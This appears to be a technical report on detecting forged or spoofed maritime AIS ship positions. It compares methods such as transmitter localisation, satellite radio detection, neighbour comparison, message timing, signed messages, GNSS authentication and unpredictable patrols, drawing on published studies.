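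A state probably has the means for the more expensive attacks, including ships to use as decoys, military transmitters, and people who might get into a port's or a ship's network. It may also need the deception to last only a few minutes, for instance to draw patrol boats away from another area. However, the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 existed only in AIS data and still caused alarm, so whoever made them had no need to fake radar contacts as well. Exposure also harms a state in ways that aren't financial, and each additional sensor it tries to deceive is another chance of being caught.

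Whether a smuggler can afford to deceive several sensors at once depends on the cargo. A very large tanker carries about 2 million barrels of oil, worth $120 million at $60 a barrel. Spending $1 million on deception would take less than 1% of that, so cost alone wouldn't stop the owner of a sanctioned cargo. But the owner has little reason to spend it while a false AIS track satisfies most distant observers. The lack of known coordinated attacks by tankers is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are too expensive, especially since nobody would have recorded the successful ones.

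If more insurers and ports check AIS tracks against satellite images, an owner who fakes a ship's AIS position will have a stronger reason to pay for a decoy or a second ship at the reported position. Either would be visible at sea and would involve more people who could reveal the scheme.

A smuggler in a small, fast boat wants to hide, and doesn't need to make sensors agree on a false ship. The smuggler can leave the boat's AIS off, and radar may miss it. Rules that require two or three sensors to detect a contact before accepting it make hiding easier, because a thermal camera may be the only sensor that detects the boat.

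## Further evidence that is harder to forge

An attacker who forges an AIS report and a matching radar contact still has to transmit the AIS message from somewhere. If the message describes a tanker 40 kilometres offshore but comes from a hill on the coast, the tanker probably doesn't exist, however convincing its radar contact looks. Attackers also have little control over what other ships report or when a patrol boat arrives, and one source outside their control is enough to contradict the false picture.

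### Locating the transmitter

Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an AIS message reaches shore station A 100 microseconds before station B, its transmitter is about 30 kilometres closer to A than to B. The points that fit this difference lie on a hyperbola. A third station gives a second hyperbola, and the transmitter is where the two cross. The method doesn't require the time of transmission, because a late message reaches every station late by the same amount. But the stations' clocks must agree, because an error of 10 microseconds in one clock changes the calculated difference in distance by 3 kilometres.

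Suppose stations A, B and C stand on a straight coast, with B 60 kilometres and C 120 kilometres from A. A false report places a tanker 40 kilometres offshore, opposite the midpoint between A and B, but the transmitter is on the coast at that midpoint. A and B alone can't expose the forgery, because the message would reach them simultaneously from either position. The reported position is 48.5 kilometres further from C than from A, but the transmitter is 60 kilometres further. The gap between the message's arrival at A and at C is therefore 38 microseconds longer than it would be from the reported position.

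Stations with direction-finding antennas can instead each measure the bearing of the signal, and the bearing lines cross at the transmitter. A one-degree error moves a line sideways by about 700 metres at 40 kilometres.

Papi, Tarchi and colleagues, in *Radiolocation and Tracking of Automatic Identification System Signals for Maritime Situational Awareness*, tested the arrival-time method for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used real messages from the Italian Coast Guard's network of 60 shore stations, so the method needed no new equipment. About 95% of the timing errors were within 13.5 microseconds, or about 4 kilometres, so the 38-microsecond discrepancy in the example would stand out. Similar systems for aircraft are accurate to a few metres, but AIS uses a narrow radio channel, which limits how precisely a receiver can time a message.

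Papi and colleagues then combined successive estimates in a Kalman filter, which works well for ships because they change course and speed slowly. In about three hours of data, the average error for the ships they examined stayed below 2 kilometres. They estimated the accuracy at a few hundred metres in the best conditions and a few kilometres in marginal ones.

The position estimate is poor when the stations all lie in roughly the same direction from the ship, because the curves then cross at a shallow angle. The curves can also cross in more than one place, which produces "ghost" positions. This method can't locate a ship heard by fewer than three stations.

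One message appeared to come from Genoa, although the ship that sent it was at sea. A base station in Genoa had repeated the message, as the AIS standard allows. An automatic check would have mistaken the ship for a fake one transmitted from shore. AIS messages include a repeat count, but a forger can set it too. A safer rule would be to accept a repeated message only if it comes from the known position of a repeater station.

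Papi and colleagues didn't test the method on false reports. They expected that comparing a single estimate with the reported position would cause many false alarms, and recommended a likelihood ratio test over a period of time, much like the one Katsilieris and colleagues built for radar.

Locating the transmitter is less useful when a ship's satellite navigation receiver has been spoofed without the crew's involvement. The AIS message comes from the ship it names, so there is no forger's transmitter to find. If the reported position is shifted by several kilometres, the stations' measurements may show the discrepancy, but they would look the same if the crew had falsified the position. A shift of a few hundred metres is too small to distinguish from the error in locating the transmitter.

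A forger can also transmit from a boat near the reported position, which costs more than transmitting from land and puts people at the scene. But if a decoy with a radar reflector also carries the transmitter, AIS, radar and the estimated transmitter location will all agree.

### Detecting ships' radio signals from satellites

Satellites can pick up signals from ships' communication and navigation equipment and calculate where they came from, even at night, in bad weather and far from shore stations. A phantom ship has no equipment, so nothing should be transmitting at its reported position. Companies that sell these detections, such as Unseenlabs and HawkEye 360, can't read a ship's name from the signal, so software has to match each detection with an AIS track.

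Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) tested this matching in *Pairing AIS with RF*. They had no access to the companies' data, so they made artificial detections from the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States. They copied the published performance of Unseenlabs' satellites, with three to four hours between detections and an average position error of about a kilometre.

Of the 17,081 detections, 10,903 had only one possible track nearby, so the match was trivial. The others had two to nine candidates. On 4,942 of these, a statistical method adapted from the alignment of biological sequences chose the right track 86% of the time. A much simpler method was right 90% of the time, and guessing would have been right 41% of the time.

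The simpler method scores each track by adding its distance from the detection divided by 6 kilometres to its time difference divided by three hours, then picks the track with the lowest score. Suppose one ship passed 500 metres from the detection but 90 minutes earlier, and another was 1.5 kilometres away at the time of the detection. The first scores 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58 and the second scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, so the method picks the second. Matching by distance alone would pick the first, and it was right only 63% of the time.

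Grimm and colleagues also removed the AIS tracks of a fifth of the ships to see whether the software could recognise a detection with no matching report. For 70% of the detections of those ships, no remaining track was close enough to be a candidate. Given a random detection from the rest and a random one that did have a matching track, the simpler method ranks them correctly about 90% of the time.

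This evidence concerns ships that are missing from AIS, whereas detecting spoofing can mean checking whether a ship that appears on AIS is really there. That check requires knowing how often a satellite fails to detect a real ship, and the simulated satellites never missed one. Until someone measures that rate, a missing radio detection can't be weighted the way a missing SAR contact can. The time between detections is also a limit, because a ship travelling at 12 knots covers 67 kilometres in three hours.

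### Comparing a ship with its neighbours

If one ship's reported position jumps inland while the ships around it report normally, the cause is probably aboard that ship, whereas a simultaneous jump by ten ships more likely has an outside cause. Comparing AIS tracks can reveal such a shared shift, which a ship can't detect with its radar if its own reported position has shifted too.

The comparison works because separate faults rarely coincide. If each ship has one chance in 1,000 of a receiver fault in any half hour, two out of three neighbours will have faults at the same time about three times in a million. But a thousand such groups watched for 60 days amount to 2.88 million half hours, so eight or nine pairs of faults would occur by chance. It therefore helps to require more ships, or to require that they all move in the same way.

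Three recent studies applied the idea to AIS data alone. Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech searched worldwide reports from more than 367,000 vessels. *Wide-Area GNSS Spoofing and Jamming Detection Using AIS-Derived Spatiotemporal Integrity Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) used the 966 million Korean messages mentioned earlier. *SeaSpoofFinder* used a public feed from stations on land.

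| | Raymaker and colleagues | Park and colleagues | *SeaSpoofFinder* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2024 to February 2025 | November and December 2024 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| What makes one ship suspicious | At least 70% of reports in 30 minutes are over 5 km from the prediction, imply over 60 knots, or are on land | Implied speed of 30 m/s (58 knots) or more, or an unusually long silence | A jump too long and too fast to be real |
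| How ships must agree | Lines drawn along their jumps cross in a cluster | Anomalies within 10 km and 30 minutes, affecting at least 60% of the ships there | At least two ships jump from within about 10 km of each other to within about 10 m |
| Result | 31 zones, 22 with strong evidence of spoofing | 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 with jamming | Repeated events in several regions, some probably false |

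#### Zones found worldwide

Raymaker and colleagues graded their 31 zones by the strength of the evidence. Outside reports corroborated spoofing in 13 zones, another nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the evidence in the last nine was only suggestive. They also considered whether crews might be falsifying positions together. This is unlikely, because the typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states and a median of 72% of the ships in a zone followed the same pattern of displacement.

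Changing the 5-kilometre threshold to any value between 2 and 10 kilometres gave the same 31 zones, but requiring 90% of reports to be anomalous instead of 70% left only 17. The number of ships affected was far less certain. In the Gulf of Mexico it was 13 by the strict rule and 1,196 if a single anomalous report was enough.

To estimate false alarms, Raymaker and colleagues ran their method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships, counting each port separately, or roughly one in 1,000. The highest rate was 0.8%, in Hamburg, where several ships were sharing an MMSI. However, one of the ports is Hong Kong, and one of the 13 corroborated zones is in the sea nearby. So some of the ports may have had spoofing, and some of the low rates may reflect missed cases. Without an independent record of which ships were spoofed, nobody can calculate the true error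 rates.

#### Errors in the AIS data

Many strange tracks have nothing to do with GNSS. Park and colleagues first removed two kinds of error from the AIS messages. Sometimes several ships use the same MMSI, so a single track seems to leap between them. Equipment also sometimes resends an old position with a new time. About 34% of the 37,460 ships had at least one of these repeated messages.

After this cleaning, about a million reports still showed impossible movement, and 86% of them came from 76 ships with persistent faults. One ship's positions had the same false offset on all 47 days that it sent reports. Only 424 of the million reports, from 134 ships, were part of the 48 spoofing events.

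Some of those events are based on very few ships. In Park and colleagues' most detailed example, two ships repeatedly jumped about 200 metres in a second while their reported speed and course hardly changed. A third ship nearby was unaffected. Two out of three is 67%, just above the 60% threshold, so a fourth ship reporting normally would have removed the event from the list. An earlier version of the paper reported 17 spoofing and 343 jamming clusters from the same messages, so the totals depend on the rules. Park and colleagues call the events "consistent with" spoofing or jamming because AIS data can't confirm the cause.

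Park and colleagues' method can also detect interference when ships fall silent. On 26 December 2024, five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped reporting for 16 minutes. Reports from 356 other ships within about 150 kilometres kept arriving, so a failure of the receiving network is unlikely. Park and colleagues classed the silence as consistent with jamming.

#### Where the studies disagree

*SeaSpoofFinder* requires the reported positions of different ships to jump to almost the same place, as they would if the ships' receivers locked onto the same false signal. Even this strict test produced probable false alarms around Amsterdam, where the same pattern recurred daily. One known cause of false alarms is a data error that briefly returns a ship's reported position to the port it left. If several ships have left the same port, their false jumps all end in the same place. The test would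 also miss the Korean example, because the two ships' reported positions each shifted by about 200 metres and stayed apart.

On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico jumped north–south or east–west simultaneously. Raymaker and colleagues classed this as newly identified spoofing and found the same event in separate data from the US government. *SeaSpoofFinder*, by contrast, discards jumps that are almost exactly north–south or east–west, because an error in only the latitude or only the longitude can cause them. Random errors wouldn't affect so many ships at once, but a fault in a shared part of the AIS system might. Navigation logs from a few of the ships would show which explanation is right, because GNSS spoofing would have changed the position shown on the bridge and an error in the AIS data wouldn't have.

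The agreement between the studies is more reassuring in the eastern Mediterranean. Raymaker and colleagues found that the reported positions of ships near Gaza jumped to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. A year later *SeaSpoofFinder*, using different data and rules, found that those of ships in Haifa harbour jumped to a point near the same airport.

Comparing a ship with its neighbours can't always rule out deliberate deception inside a spoofing zone. A captain who wants to hide a port call can falsify the ship's position while real interference is shifting everyone else's, and the ship may look like one more victim. A forger could also invent a group of AIS ships that shift together, so at least some of the affected ships should have a long history of normal reports.

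### Timing checks on AIS transmissions

Ships take turns to transmit on AIS. Each channel has 2,250 slots per minute, and a ship uses GNSS time to know when its slot begins. According to Papi and colleagues, a transmission should start within 104 microseconds of the correct time. A station can therefore compare a message's arrival time with the time expected from the reported position.

If a ship reports a position 150 kilometres away, its message should arrive about 500 microseconds after its slot begins. If it arrives after only 50, it was almost certainly sent from much closer, because even a ship that has lost GNSS time and synchronises with other AIS stations should be no more than 312 microseconds out. But a message from 20 kilometres away takes only 67 microseconds to arrive, less than the permitted error, so the check can't distinguish a ship there from a transmitter beside the station.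 A forger can also time a transmission to arrive at one station when expected. Doing this for three stations at once is much harder, so comparing arrival times between stations gives stronger evidence.

Transmission timing might also distinguish a ship receiving counterfeit GNSS signals from one whose crew is falsifying its position. Counterfeit signals often carry the wrong time, as they did in the Elbe tests, so several affected ships might all transmit early or late by the same amount. A ship whose crew falsifies only its position would still transmit on time. But counterfeit signals that carry the correct time would not cause a timing error, and Papi and colleagues measured timing errors only to locate ships, not to detect spoofing. The AIS standard doesn't let stations discard a message because of its timing, so a timing error can raise suspicion but can't keep the ship off the screen.

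### Authentication

#### Signed AIS messages

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a ship's secret key wrote the message and that nobody has changed it since. If the signature also covers the full date and time, it prevents someone from replaying an old voyage, but it still doesn't prove that the reported position is right.

Signing would protect the ships that do it even if few others did. Once stations know that a particular ship always signs, an unsigned message in its name is suspicious. For other ships, a missing signature is stronger evidence of a false report when more ships sign. If 5% of real ships sign, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a report is false by only 1.05, but if 99% sign, it multiplies them by 100.

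AIS is a long way from requiring authentication. The 2026 edition of the standard did not introduce it, and the British and Irish signature scheme remains an optional addition.

#### Authenticated navigation signals

GNSS authentication is further along. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began offering it as an operational service in July 2025, and the United States has been testing an equivalent for GPS. A Galileo satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code from its navigation data, sends the code, and reveals the key shortly afterwards. The receiver stores the data and checks the code when the key arrives. A forger can't calculate a valid code before the key is public.

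This proves that the satellites' orbit and clock data came from Galileo, but it doesn't verify the signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. Genuine signals recorded and rebroadcast by an attacker would carry valid codes and still give a false position. The receiver also needs the approximate time from another source, or it may accept a code forged after the key became public.

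A ship benefits only if its receiver makes the check and does not fall back on unauthenticated signals. Many receivers at sea are older than the service. With a receiver that does check, some spoofing can cause a visible loss of position instead of a false position. On a ship like the *MSC Antonia*, the crew would then have known to navigate by other means.

#### Recognising the transmitter

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) proposes identifying ships by their radio signals, which requires no changes to the ships. Small imperfections in a transmitter's hardware affect its signal, and a forger who controls a message's content does not control these imperfections. A shore station first enrols ships by recording their signals on earlier visits. It then checks whether a new signal matches any enrolled ship, which can expose an unenrolled transmitter, and whether it matches the ship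 named in the message, which can expose an enrolled ship using another's identity.

Ships visiting for the first time would fail the first test, as would a ship that had replaced its AIS set, so a port with many new visitors would see many false alarms. A ship must also be the one it claims to be when it is enrolled. A ship that reports a false position using its own name and transmitter would pass both tests.

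### Observations the attacker can't anticipate

An attacker can prepare for a sensor whose schedule is known. For example, the European Space Agency publishes its plans for Sentinel-1, so the owner of a tanker that falsifies its position could have the ship, or a decoy, at the reported position when the satellite passes.

Suppose a ship falsifies its position for 24 hours and satellites photograph the area once every six days on average. If the owner knows the schedule, the ship can avoid every image. If the images come at random times, the chance of at least one during the deception is about 15%. Four images a day at random times, from several satellite operators, would raise the chance to about 98%, but only to about 15% if the deception lasted an hour. Some images will also miss the ship, as the earlier detection rates showed.

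Using images from several satellite operators helps only if their observations are independent. Two companies may sell the same images, and an attacker who can read a coastguard's requests will know when to expect a satellite. A decoy may also fool several radar satellites at once, so some images should be high-resolution optical ones.

Patrol boats and aircraft can get close enough to read a ship's name and can follow it for hours, but they are expensive and often too slow to check a phantom that lasts a few minutes. A coastguard that sends patrols only to mismatches will never find successful coordinated spoofing, because it produces no mismatch. Some patrols should therefore go to randomly chosen ships whose AIS reports match their radar and camera contacts.

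Random checks are slow to find rare deceptions. If one matched ship in 200 is a phantom, 50 checks have about a 22% chance of finding at least one, and 200 checks have about a 63% chance. More frequent checks on ships bound for a sensitive port or cable would improve the odds of catching a deception where it would do the most harm, as long as some checks remain random.

The table compares these kinds of evidence. The last column assumes that the attacker has sent a false AIS report and created a radar contact to match it.

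| Evidence | Phantom ship | Displaced report | Coordinated spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the transmitter | Exposes one sent from elsewhere, if at least three well-placed stations receive it | Can show a shift of several kilometres, but not who caused it | Exposes it unless the transmitter is near the reported position |
| Satellite radio detection | May find nothing transmitting there; reliability unmeasured | May find the ship at its true position if the shift is well over a kilometre | As for a phantom, unless a decoy also transmits |
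| Comparing neighbours | Little use against a single phantom | Separates regional spoofing from one ship's fault or lie; misses small shifts and quiet waters | Little use |
| Timing of AIS messages | Can expose a distant phantom sent from nearby | May reveal false GNSS time; untested | As for a phantom |
| Signed AIS messages | Exposes the use of a signing ship's name | No use, since the ship signs its false position | Exposes a borrowed name, but not the false contact |
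| Authenticated GNSS | No use | Stops some GNSS spoofing, but not a dishonest crew | No use |
| Recognising the transmitter | Exposes a stranger using an enrolled ship's name | No use | As for a phantom |
| Unpredictable images and patrols | Expose it if they arrive in time | Can find the reported position empty and the ship elsewhere | Expose it, though a decoy may require a close look |
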